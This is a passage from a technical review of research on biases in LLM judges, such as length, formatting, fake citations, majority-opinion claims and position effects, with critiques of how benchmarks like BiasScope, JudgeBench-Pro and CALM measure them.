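*P* = σ(*a* − *b* + *γz*).

Here *z* measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. In practice, length, headings, lists and bold text each have their own term. The calculation estimates the strengths and the style effects together from all the votes.

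Suppose *γ* is 0.3 and A's answers usually exceed B's by two units of style. If the models are equally strong, A still wins about 65% of the votes, because σ(0.3 × 2) ≈ 0.65. An ordinary leaderboard would put A ahead, while style control would rank the two equally. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, has a similar correction in the length-controlled win rates that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 (cited in *Judging the Judges*).

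The correction relies on an association between length and winning, but longer answers can win because they are more thorough. The formula then attributes some of the value of thoroughness to length and removes it from the model's estimated strength. Soumik's pairs avoid this problem by changing the formatting while keeping the content the same, but they can't show whether a preference for formatting is legitimate.

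Style control also adjusts model rankings but leaves the individual votes unchanged. Arena votes used to test a judge therefore still reflect voters' taste for length and formatting, even if the leaderboard has corrected for it.

### Panels of models as a substitute for truth

When human votes are too expensive or too inconsistent, researchers can use the majority verdict of several other models as the label. This works well if the models make independent mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority in

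0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of pairs.

Shared mistakes remove most of this advantage. Suppose a shared taste leads all three judges to the wrong answer on 15% of pairs, and their other mistakes are independent. If each judge is still right on 80% of pairs overall, the majority is right on only 84%. Adding more judges with the same taste could never raise this above 85%. If a judge under test has that taste too, its wrong answers on those 15% of pairs would count as correct.

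LLM judges seem to have much in common. On Chatbot Arena, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of the pairs where neither judge called a tie, but with people on only 83% to 87%. People's votes are noisier than the judges' verdicts, which explains some of this difference. The rest could come from tastes the judges share, but agreement rates alone can't separate the two causes.

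A preference that judges share could skew a panel's labels. In Soumik's markdown results, four of the five judges favored markdown and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Any panel of three would therefore include at least two judges that favor markdown, and its labels would tend to favor markdown too. Measured against those labels, GPT-4o would look like the least accurate judge, even though its verdicts were closest to the human rate.

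In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) discuss these risks for search engines, where LLM judges decide which documents are relevant to a query. They recommend a majority vote that leaves out any model related to the system being evaluated, which deals with the most obvious kind of self-preference. But they warn that models from different developers learn from overlapping texts, so a model not directly related to the system may still favor its output. They add that LLM judges can share cultural biases and penalize valid but unconventional answers, and that a majority vote would reinforce both problems.

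Dietz and colleagues' clearest evidence concerns a single judge, Umbrela. They used it to reorder the results of search systems from a 2024 competition, then scored the new rankings with both Umbrela and human labels. The reordering raised the scores based on human labels, but Umbrela's own scores were much too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored twelve systems above 0.95, while human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human labels disagreed about which system was better in 18% of comparisons, more than twice the rate before the reordering. A panel could make the same kind of mistake if the judge under test resembled its members.

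A panel's labels are more reliable for some bias tests than for others. If the panel labels the original pairs and researchers add a fake citation afterwards, the panel's preference for citations can't affect the labels. But length and formatting are part of the original answers, so the panel's preferences about them can affect the labels.

Researchers can check a panel by having several people label a sample of the same pairs. They need to compare the labels pair by pair, because agreement on a ranking of systems can hide disagreement about individual answers. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, although the measures' correlation with people's individual ratings ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

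## What happens when biases are injected into pairs with a known right answer?

An answer key removes the worry that the labels reflect tastes the judge shares. But if a judge makes a new mistake after an answer is rewritten to add a cue, the cue may not be the cause, because the rewrite can change the answer in other ways too.

*BiasScope*, by Peng Lai and colleagues, searches for biases automatically and tests them on JudgeBench.

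### How BiasScope searches for biases

The search uses two models: the judge under test and a stronger "teacher", Qwen2.5 72B. It starts from a list of seven known biases, among them length, authority and emotional tone. Each round has five steps:

1. The teacher takes pairs from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. It rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show a bias drawn at random from the list, leaving the final result word for word the same.
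2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. Only its mistakes go on to the next step.
3. The judge explains each mistaken choice again in more detail, which may reveal more of what swayed it.
4. The teacher reads the explanations, decides whether a bias caused each mistake, and names and defines it. It then merges near-duplicates and drops biases already on the list.
5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in all 620 JudgeBench pairs to show one candidate bias. If the judge's error rate is higher than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list.

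The next round uses the longer list, and the search runs for at most four rounds. The second explanation adds little, raising the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another. A model's account of its own choice can be wrong, so the explanations only supply ideas, and the evidence has to come from step 5.

Lai and colleagues use JudgeBench for that step because its labels record correctness. They argue that length and other biases could affect the results on data labeled by preference. This is a good reason to avoid such data here, since voters may have the same biases.

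### How much the error rate rose

The table gives each judge's error rate on the original pairs and its average error rate across the biases that passed step 5. The last four columns show how many points the error rate rose in each subject.

| Judge | Biases kept | Error before | Error after | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | +10.6 | −0.4 | +5.7 | +0.3 |
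| InternLM3 8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | +10.7 | +3.6 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | +15.8 | +11.4 | +7.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | +12.7 | +7.3 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | +15.7 | +9.1 | +11.3 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | +9.9 | +10.7 | +8.1 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | +2.5 | +5.9 | +4.7 | +10.7 |

On average, error rose by 6.9 points overall, and by 11.1 in mathematics, 6.8 in coding, 6.1 in knowledge and 5.5 in reasoning. The increase was largest in mathematics for five of the seven judges, and in reasoning for the two Qwen models at the bottom of the table.

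Lai and colleagues note that the search finds fewer biases in larger Qwen2.5 models (48, 27 and 19) and infer that biases affect stronger judges less. The error rates don't support this. The largest model, 14B, had its error rise by 10.1 points, more than twice as much as the smallest, 1.5B. The 1.5B model was already close to guessing, so a cue couldn't lower its accuracy much. It also made more mistakes for the teacher to examine, which probably increased the number of biases found.

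### Would the error have risen anyway?

The reported rise covers only biases that raised the error rate, and Lai and colleagues measured it on the same pairs they used to decide which biases to keep. This inflates the average, because biases that produced more errors by chance were kept and those that produced fewer by chance were dropped. For Qwen3 8B, a bias called "moral licensing" (excusing bad conduct because of earlier good conduct) passed with an error rate of 37.1%, against 36.7% on the original pairs, a difference of two or three pairs. The judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, so the same result would have failed in a later round.

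A rough calculation shows how much luck could add. Suppose a cue has no systematic effect, but rewriting changes the correctness of 17% of the verdicts, equally often in each direction. Over 620 pairs, the change in the error rate then has a standard deviation of

√(0.17 / 620) = 1.7 points.

About half of such cues would pass, and those would show an average rise of 0.8 × 1.7 ≈ 1.3 points. Luck could therefore explain the result for moral licensing, but not an average rise of 6.9 points. Choosing the biases on half of the pairs and measuring them on the other half would remove the inflation.

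The lack of a neutral rewrite is a more serious problem. The teacher is told to write clearly, persuasively and with logical flow as well as to add the cue, and a 72-billion-parameter model may make a wrong answer more convincing just by polishing it. The judge is also asked which answer is "more helpful/accurate", so a judge that rewards a more helpful explanation is partly following its instructions. If the teacher also rewrote the same wrong answers for clarity alone, researchers could subtract the effect of polishing.

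The biases with the largest effects on Qwen3 8B make this worry more plausible. Its error rate was 46.8% for "elaboration bias", 46.7% for "educational bias", 46.4% for "accuracy bias" (a preference for answers that look precise), 45.7% for "educational value bias" and 45.1% for "explanation bias". These could be the same effect under five names, where a fuller explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

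Lai and colleagues tried other teachers to check whether the teacher was creating false biases. They expected a weaker teacher to create more of them. Instead, Llama's error rate rose from 41.7% to 47.7% with the smaller gpt-oss-20b as the teacher and to 53.8% with gpt-oss-120b. They conclude that the effects are mostly genuine. But a stronger model also writes more persuasively, so the same pattern could appear even if the cues had no effect.

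Their check of the final answers is more convincing. A rewrite might accidentally correct the wrong answer, and a judge that chose it would then be right. To test for this, they had gpt-oss-120b check whether the two answers in a pair gave the same result. The results matched in 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%) and in 157 of 1,838 rewritten pairs (8.5%), which came from three of the biases. Even if a judge switched to every newly corrected answer, its error rate would rise by only about 2 points. JudgeBench shouldn't contain any pairs with matching results, however, so the 6.6% means that either the checker made mistakes or some of the original labels are wrong.

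### Can truncation separate length from the cue?

The rewrites also made answers longer, although for most biases the teacher was told to keep the length about the same. To test whether length explained the rise, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. They used RewardBench for this test because cutting JudgeBench answers could interfere too much with the judge's verdict.

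| Version of the worse answer | Llama: tokens | Llama: error | Mistral: tokens | Mistral: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 183 | 24.9% | 210 | 34.7% |
| Rewritten with various cues | 241 | 46.4% | 276 | 54.7% |
| Rewritten with various cues, then cut | 170 | 27.9% | 196 | 36.1% |
| Rewritten only to be longer | 375 | 58.5% | 426 | 65.7% |
| Rewritten only to be longer, then cut | 175 | 24.6% | 199 | 29.9% |

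Shortening the answers reduced the rise in Llama's error from 21.5 points to 3.0, and the rise in Mistral's from 20.0 points to 1.4. Lai and colleagues take the remaining rise, which averages 2.2 points, as evidence that the cues matter apart from length.

The test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the cues, because cutting an answer removes any part of the cue that comes near the end, such as a closing explanation or a citation. It can also remove the conclusion, which gives the judge a good reason to reject the answer. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose error rate on the padded answers fell to 29.9% after the cut, below the 34.7% for the originals. The remaining 2.2 points may therefore understate the effect of the cues, while the full rise of about 20 points includes the effect of length.

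The answers rewritten only to be longer give a rough estimate of how much of the rise in error comes from length. For Llama, lengthening added 192 tokens and raised error by 33.6 points, or 0.175 points per token. At that rate, the 58 tokens added along with the various cues would account for about 10 of the 21.5 points. The same calculation for Mistral gives about 9.5 of the 20.0 points. Length could explain around half of the rise, or more if the first extra tokens have the largest effect. A proper test would compare each rewritten answer with a neutral one of the same length.

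### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used their method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They used ten biases found in Qwen2.5 1.5B to rewrite each of the 620 wrong answers in ten ways, giving 6,200 pairs. They kept only the 1,341 pairs on which another judge, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer in both orders. Four trained annotators then checked these pairs, and 163 were dropped because the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

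| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

The average error rate is 25.9 points higher on JudgeBench-Pro. The whole increase can't be attributed to the cues, because the filter selects hard pairs as well as effective cues. For example, if 30% of pairs are hard, and every judge errs on 80% of the hard pairs and 10% of the easy ones, each judge errs on 31% of all pairs. Among the pairs that one judge gets wrong, about 77% are hard, and a second judge errs on 64% of them, so selection alone roughly doubles the error rate.

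Lai and colleagues compare JudgeBench-Pro with all of JudgeBench, including the easy pairs that the filter removed. A fair comparison would give each judge the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs.

Filtering for pairs that a judge gets wrong also selects mislabeled pairs, because a good judge will usually disagree with a wrong label and the filter counts that as a failure. Suppose 3% of the labels are reversed, and Qwen3-32B disagrees with 80% of those but only 20% of the correct labels. The filter then keeps 2.4% + 19.4% = 21.8% of the pairs, and 11% of those have reversed labels. All ten rewrites of a mislabeled pair could pass the filter, so one bad label might count ten times.

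Pairs with matching answers made up 12% of those that passed the filter, compared with 8.5% in the earlier sample of rewrites. This also suggests that faults accumulated, though different checkers produced the two figures. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.92) and should have removed most of these pairs. But checking whether two answers match doesn't catch a reversed label, because those answers do differ. For ambiguous questions, the annotators also consulted DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The last two were later tested as judges, which may have lowered their error rates slightly.

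GPT-4o's 74.7% therefore doesn't measure how often biases mislead it in ordinary use. The benchmark keeps only the 22% of rewritten pairs on which Qwen3-32B failed in both orders. The cues also appear only in wrong answers, whereas in practice right answers can have citations and detailed explanations too. Comparing each judge's error rate on all 6,200 rewrites with its error rate on the 620 originals would give a better estimate of the cues' average effect.

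JudgeBench-Pro is more useful as a stress test, but a judge's score also depends on how closely its weaknesses resemble Qwen3-32B's. On the reasoning pairs, Doubao's error rate fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, while GPT-4o's rose from 42.3% to 80.7%. Doubao could apparently solve most of the problems that Qwen3-32B got wrong.

### JudgeBiasBench and the opposite filter

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from pairs that a strong judge got right. The labels are human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset, so the "right" answer is only the one people preferred. The benchmark covers twelve biases and started with 500 pairs for each. For most biases, Zhou and colleagues rewrote both answers in the way described earlier. They left the answers unchanged to test majority opinion and position. For gender and race, they put a phrase such as "I am a woman" before the preferred answer.

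Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the pairs with rewritten answers or identity phrases, and Zhou and colleagues dropped any pair where it disagreed with the human label. This removed about a third of the pairs with rewritten answers, 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs. A short identity phrase can't make an answer much worse, so Gemini probably either disagreed with many of those labels from the start or was swayed by the phrase.

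The filter reduces label errors but also removes cues that fooled Gemini. JudgeBiasBench probably understates how often such cues mislead a judge as a result, while JudgeBench-Pro overstates it.

The table shows the bias sensitivity rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong, for some of the 18 judges. The last column covers all twelve biases.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Formatting | Majority opinion | Position | Race | Overall |
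|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 29.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 62.5% | 53.2% | 25.2% | 30.8% | 30.1% | 42.4% |

Prometheus did worst, even though it was trained specifically as a judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training may teach judges to rely on superficial features. The two best reward models in their study each had a rate of 11.4%, close to the best general-purpose models. But this average leaves out position and the two cues in the judge's prompt, which don't apply to models that score each answer alone. All these rates include some noise.

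Zhou and colleagues also trained a judge, Qwen2.5 7B, to resist the biases. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 72.1% on the original pairs and from 61.4% to 77.4% on the altered ones. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. This one may have learned to count them against an answer. A weakness in the test's design lets this work, since citations, extra length and similar features always favor the worse answer. Such a judge might wrongly reject good answers that have citations.

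### Fake citations and newer judges

Newer models are still vulnerable to fake citations. Yin and colleagues tested three judges with the confident wording and fake citations described earlier, then repeated the tests with prompts that warned the judges about the bias.

| Judge | Accuracy with confident wording | Accuracy with fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
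| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The warning left both answers unchanged, so the mistakes the judge corrected after it are unlikely to have come from poor knowledge or bad rewriting. But only the wrong answers have citations, so a judge could score perfectly by rejecting any answer that cites a source. Repeating the test with citations on the right answers would show whether the warning improved the judge's reasoning or just reversed its preference.

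Asking Claude to review its own verdicts corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 for the warning. In a typical failure, Claude's review identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, changed only 3.1% of its correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench's authority test. This lower figure doesn't mean that later Claude models are more easily swayed by citations, because the questions and measures differ, and Yin and colleagues did not use another judge to filter out pairs on which the citations were most effective. Subramanian also found a large effect without such a filter. On the pairs released with CALM, fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every generative judge, including Claude Opus with thinking.

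### Cues that leave the answers unchanged

Putting the cue in the judge's prompt leaves the answers unchanged, so rewriting cannot affect the results. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) did this with pairs of programs, one of them labeled better. It used twelve cues and three kinds of task: writing code, repairing it and writing tests for it.

Cues generally raised accuracy when they favored the better program and lowered it when they favored the worse one. This is strong evidence of bias, because the code itself had not changed. A biased judge therefore looks more capable than it is if the cue happens to be on the better answer. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from an irrelevant distraction, which cut its accuracy on test-writing from 77.5% to 62.5%.

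Zhao and colleagues also found that some judges often fail to give a usable verdict. A Qwen model specialized in code gave one about 99% of the time, but a general Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time, often writing until it ran out of space. If a cue changes how often a judge gives a usable verdict, the judge's measured accuracy can change even if its preferences don't.

### Scoring one answer at a time

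In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) injected biases into single answers, which judges scored from 1 to 10. From 142 questions, they kept the 50 whose original answers GPT-4o scored highest. GPT-4o then wrote eleven altered versions of each answer, one for each bias. With the originals, this gave 600 answers for six judges to score. They used no answer key, though one of the eleven alterations added a factual error.

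Most altered answers scored lower than the originals. On average, GPT-4o gave the originals 9.12, the longer versions 8.78, the versions with a factual error 4.00, and those with an irrelevant or incorrect authority 3.94. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lowered their scores by more than five points for a factual error.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the judges are robust because they penalize biased answers. This is reasonable for the factual error, which makes an answer worse and isn't a bias in the sense used here, but less convincing for the authority cue. If an irrelevant reference leaves the rest of an answer intact, a robust judge should give it nearly the same score, and a drop of more than five points is very large. If the reference made the answer wrong or misleading, the lower score may be fair, but then the test doesn't measure authority bias.

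Gao and colleagues kept an altered version of an answer only if GPT-4o scored it at least 9, and otherwise sent it back for improvement. Yet the same judge later gave the authority versions an average of 3.94. Noise in the first scores could explain a small drop, but hardly one this large. The judge's prompt may have changed between the two steps, or the filter may not have worked as described, so it is unclear what the low score measures.

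In a further experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 original answers and another on 50 altered ones, then had judges score each copy's replies to the other 92 questions. GPT-4o scored the copy trained on original answers higher (8.86 to 8.46), while JudgeLM, a model trained for judging, scored the copy trained on altered answers slightly higher (8.57 to 8.51). Without an independent check of the replies, we can't tell from the scores which judge was right.

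### Judges that reject correct code

Correct programs make single verdicts easier to check. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 programming tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one. Five models reviewed one program at a time, without running it, and judged whether it met the requirements. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

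The table shows how often the judges rejected correct programs.

| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
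| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

GPT-4o became stricter with both correct and faulty programs. On HumanEval, the longest prompt reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 4 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. Its overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%. The effect on the other models was usually smaller, and asking for an explanation sometimes reduced their false rejections slightly.

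Every prompt used the same programs and requirements, so unclear requirements or faulty reference programs may explain some of the rejections but not the increase. The longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't influence the verdict. Instead, the request for an explanation and a fix seems to bias GPT-4o toward finding a fault, much as a claim about majority opinion biases a judge toward one answer.

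The explanations fit this account. Almost half of the explanations for rejecting correct code alleged a logic error, often without an example to prove it, and another 14% invented a requirement. Jin and Chen also found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, it rejected the program and then gave an explanation that supported accepting it.

They propose running both the original program and the judge's suggested fix, and overturning the judge's rejection if both pass the tests and behave alike. This can show that the judge was wrong, but it requires good tests, and a developer who has those may not need the judge's verdict on correctness.

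A pairwise test such as JudgeBench could miss this problem. If a prompt makes a judge equally strict with both programs, the judge may still pick the correct one and score well, even though it would reject that program if shown it alone.

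## Are judges swayed more on preference data than on factual questions?

Two studies have tested judges on both kinds of data. Ye and colleagues concluded from CALM that bias was "more pronounced" on preference pairs, which they call alignment data. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, false claims about majority opinion did far more damage on preference data, but false claims of authority did more damage on factual questions. In both studies the two kinds of data differ in much more than their labels, so neither shows that the type of label caused the difference in bias.

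### CALM used different cues on different data

CALM tested length, emotional tone and fallacies only on factual pairs. It tested position, majority opinion, authority, distraction, model names and the supposed identity of an answer's author only on preference pairs. Because it tested no cue on both, any difference in how much judges were swayed on the two kinds of data could just as well come from the cues.

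The table gives the average over CALM's six judges. It leaves out the fallacy test, where it is unclear whether a changed verdict counts for or against the judge. The last column gives the Bias Impact Score, which is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate.

| Cue | Data | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Factual | 69.1% | 99.2% | 30 points |
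| Length | Factual | 91.9% | 99.2% | 7 points |
| Majority opinion | Preference | 68.8% | 89.8% | 21 points |
| Position | Preference | 75.6% | 89.8% | 14 points |
| Distraction | Preference | 78.5% | 89.8% | 11 points |
| Authority | Preference | 78.9% | 89.8% | 11 points |
| Author's identity | Preference | 81.3% | 89.8% | 9 points |
| Model names | Preference | 86.3% | 89.8% | 4 points |

The judges were much noisier on preference pairs. Given the same pair twice, they repeated between 97.0% and 99.9% of their verdicts on factual pairs, depending on the judge, but only between 85.6% and 92.5% on preference pairs. Even a cue with no effect would therefore have produced a robustness rate about nine points lower on preference data than on factual data.

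The clearest case is GPT-4-Turbo, whose robustness rate was 85.8% when the prompt revealed the models' names, 85.5% when it mentioned an author's identity and 84.6% when an answer had a fake citation. All three rates are within one percentage point of its consistency rate of 85.6%, so the cues explain almost none of the apparent bias.

After noise is subtracted, the largest effect in CALM comes from emotional tone, which was tested on factual data and accounts for 30 points. Majority opinion, tested on preference data, accounts for 21. The two factual cues in the table average 19 points and the six preference cues average 12. Including the fallacy test as an ordinary robustness rate lowers the factual average to 13. These averages don't show that judges are more biased on facts, because they depend on which cues happened to be tested on which data. Without emotional tone, the preference average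 would again be higher.

The three cues tested on 150 pairs (majority opinion, authority and identity) also have wide margins of error. A robustness rate of 69% has a 95% margin of about 7 points either way with 150 pairs and 4 points with 500. Ye and colleagues give each judge a single consistency rate for all the preference data, so the subtraction is less certain for these three cues.

For the factual set, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a fairly good answer and another with complete reasoning but lower overall quality. The preference pairs came from existing datasets, with no deliberate gap in quality between the answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that this difference in quality explains their result, which the next section discusses.

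Calling the first set "factual" can also mislead. Its questions have checkable answers, but the worse answer in a pair can still be correct. In the dot-product example, both answers gave 11. In JudgeBench, by contrast, one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong.

The label type can't have directly lowered CALM's robustness rates, because those rates are calculated without labels. CALM used labels only to choose which answer would receive some of the cues.

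### The same cues on both kinds of data

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* avoids CALM's main problem by testing each cue on both kinds of data. The preference data are Emerton-DPO, Orca-DPO, Py-DPO and Truthy-DPO. As described earlier, not all of their labels are human votes. The factual data are multiple-choice questions from four MMLU-Pro subjects. Five models served as judges. The researchers ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the results.

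They attached the false majority opinion or authority to a wrong answer. To test distraction, they added an irrelevant remark to the right answer and, separately, to a wrong one. To test position, they moved the right answer to first or last place. The table gives the average effects on accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | Majority opinion | Authority | Distraction on the right answer | Right answer last rather than first |
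|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | −38 | +8 | −18 | +10 |
| Orca-DPO | −26 | +2 | −9 | +7 |
| Py-DPO | −19 | −1 | −7 | +4 |
| Truthy-DPO | −17 | −1 | −6 | +7 |
| Mathematics | −4 | −14 | −1 | −10 |
| Chemistry | 0 | −16 | +1 | −8 |
| History | −2 | −17 | −3 | −3 |
| Psychology | −2 | −11 | −3 | −4 |

The results for majority opinion fit CALM's conclusion very well. Even the least affected preference set lost 17 points of accuracy, while no factual subject lost more than 4. The results for distraction show the same pattern, but the effects are smaller. When the distracting remark was attached to a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points on preference data and changed by at most 2 on facts, so the judges seem to have marked down whichever answer the remark was about.

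Authority cues reverse the pattern, swaying judges more on factual questions than on preference data. The researchers suggest that judges trust expertise more when they are unsure about a technical question. DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell 3 points in mathematics, where it scored 94% without the cue, and 17 points in history, where it scored 69%. The averages across judges fit less well, because accuracy fell slightly more in history than in chemistry, even though chemistry was harder for the judges.

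The position of the right answer had effects of similar size on the two kinds of data, but in opposite directions. The judges did better on preference data when the right answer came second, and on factual questions when it came first. DeepSeek-V3 shows the reversal most clearly. Its accuracy was 20 to 54 points higher on the four preference sets when the right answer was in second place, but 7 to 20 points lower in the four factual subjects when the right answer was in last place.

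Averaging over judges also hides much of the position bias. On Emerton-DPO, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored 14 and 25 points higher when the right answer came first, while the three DeepSeek models scored 11 to 54 points higher when it came second. These opposite preferences partly cancel in the average, leaving the 10 points in the table. The average size of the effect, regardless of direction, was 26 points.

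### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The study compares reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary models. It includes two pairs of related models. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from the same family as DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason. The next table gives each judge's average loss of accuracy over four datasets for the two largest effects.

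| Judge | Reasoning model? | Majority opinion, preference data | Authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 7 points | 7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 37 points | 14 points |
| R1-70b | Yes | 28 points | 20 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 33 points | 22 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 21 points | 11 points |

The researchers write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion. But in their figures, for each family with both kinds of model, the reasoning model lost 9 or 12 points less than the ordinary one. GPT-4o lost the least of all, but the study includes no reasoning counterpart for it, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

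Reasoning has no consistent effect on the response to authority. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much as DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70b lost more than Llama.

The finding that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions partly reflects how well DeepSeek-R1 answers those questions on its own. It scored between 92% and 97% on mathematics without a cue, and a judge that has already worked out the answer is unlikely to be swayed by one. R1-70b, also a reasoning model, scored between 37% and 57% on mathematics, and an authority cue lowered its score by 19 points.

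### Ten options instead of two

The factual questions have ten options, while each preference comparison has two answers. This affects the two main measures in different ways.

Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among *m* options on the rest. Its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

If the judge answers every question a second time with no cue, it repeats all the answers it knows and, by luck, 1/*m* of its guesses. Its consistency rate is therefore given by the same expression. For *k* = 50%, both measures are 75% with two options and 55% with ten. The judge knows half the answers in both cases, but noise changes 25% of its verdicts with two options and 45% with ten.

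On hard factual questions, the study found low robustness but flat accuracy. With the majority-opinion cue, 41% of chemistry answers changed, yet average accuracy was 50% both before and after. On Truthy-DPO, only 17% of verdicts changed, but accuracy fell by 17 points. The cue therefore looks more than twice as strong in chemistry as on Truthy-DPO when measured by robustness rate, but harmless in chemistry when measured by accuracy.

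Guessing could explain all the changes in chemistry, since a judge with 50% accuracy in this simple model would change half its answers without any cue. The judge may also have switched some answers from one wrong option to another that the majority supposedly favored, which would be a real effect of the cue but wouldn't change its accuracy. The study doesn't report consistency rates, so nobody can separate these explanations. Under majority opinion, GPT-4o changed 63% of its chemistry answers, more than the guessing model predicts, while its accuracy fell by only 10 points. Switches between wrong options are a plausible reason for the extra changes.

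A less accurate judge has fewer right verdicts to lose, but this explains little of the result for majority opinion. As a share of the initially right verdicts, the net loss was between 25% and 52% on preference data and at most 7% on factual questions.

The number of options may matter more by changing what the cue supports. If a judge is told that 90% of people prefer the wrong one of two full answers, the claim supports the only alternative to the right answer. The same claim about one of ten options may support an implausible answer, and the judge has eight other wrong options to consider.

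The tasks also differ. On preference data, the model compares two answers that somebody else wrote, while on MMLU-Pro it answers multiple-choice questions itself. JudgeBench turned MMLU-Pro questions into a judging task by pairing full solutions, but this study used the original options. Its factual results therefore show how far a false hint misleads a model that is solving a problem. A model might respond differently to the same hint when checking someone else's solution.

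Even by subject, the datasets don't divide cleanly into subjective and factual. Truthy-DPO is about factual accuracy and Py-DPO contains programs, so much of the "subjective" data covers things that can be checked. Majority opinion hurt judges' performance less on these two sets than on Emerton-DPO and Orca-DPO. With only four sets, this could be chance, but it would fit the idea that subject matter matters more than the kind of label.

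### Baselines that drift and entries that can't be right

Each of the four tests has its own baseline, the accuracy without a cue. These baselines should be nearly equal, since they measure the same model on the same kind of unchanged question, but some differ from each other by more than the effects the study reports.

| Baseline accuracy | Majority opinion | Authority | Position | Distraction |
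|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-70b, mathematics | 37% | 57% | 56% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chemistry | 76% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, Emerton-DPO | 76% | 66% | 78% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Emerton-DPO | 70% | 54% | 65% | 70% |

Both main findings hold when each result under a cue is compared with the average baseline from the other three tests. Majority opinion still lowers scores by 19 to 35 points on preference data, while its effect on factual questions ranges from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5. Authority still lowers scores on factual questions by 9 to 16 points.

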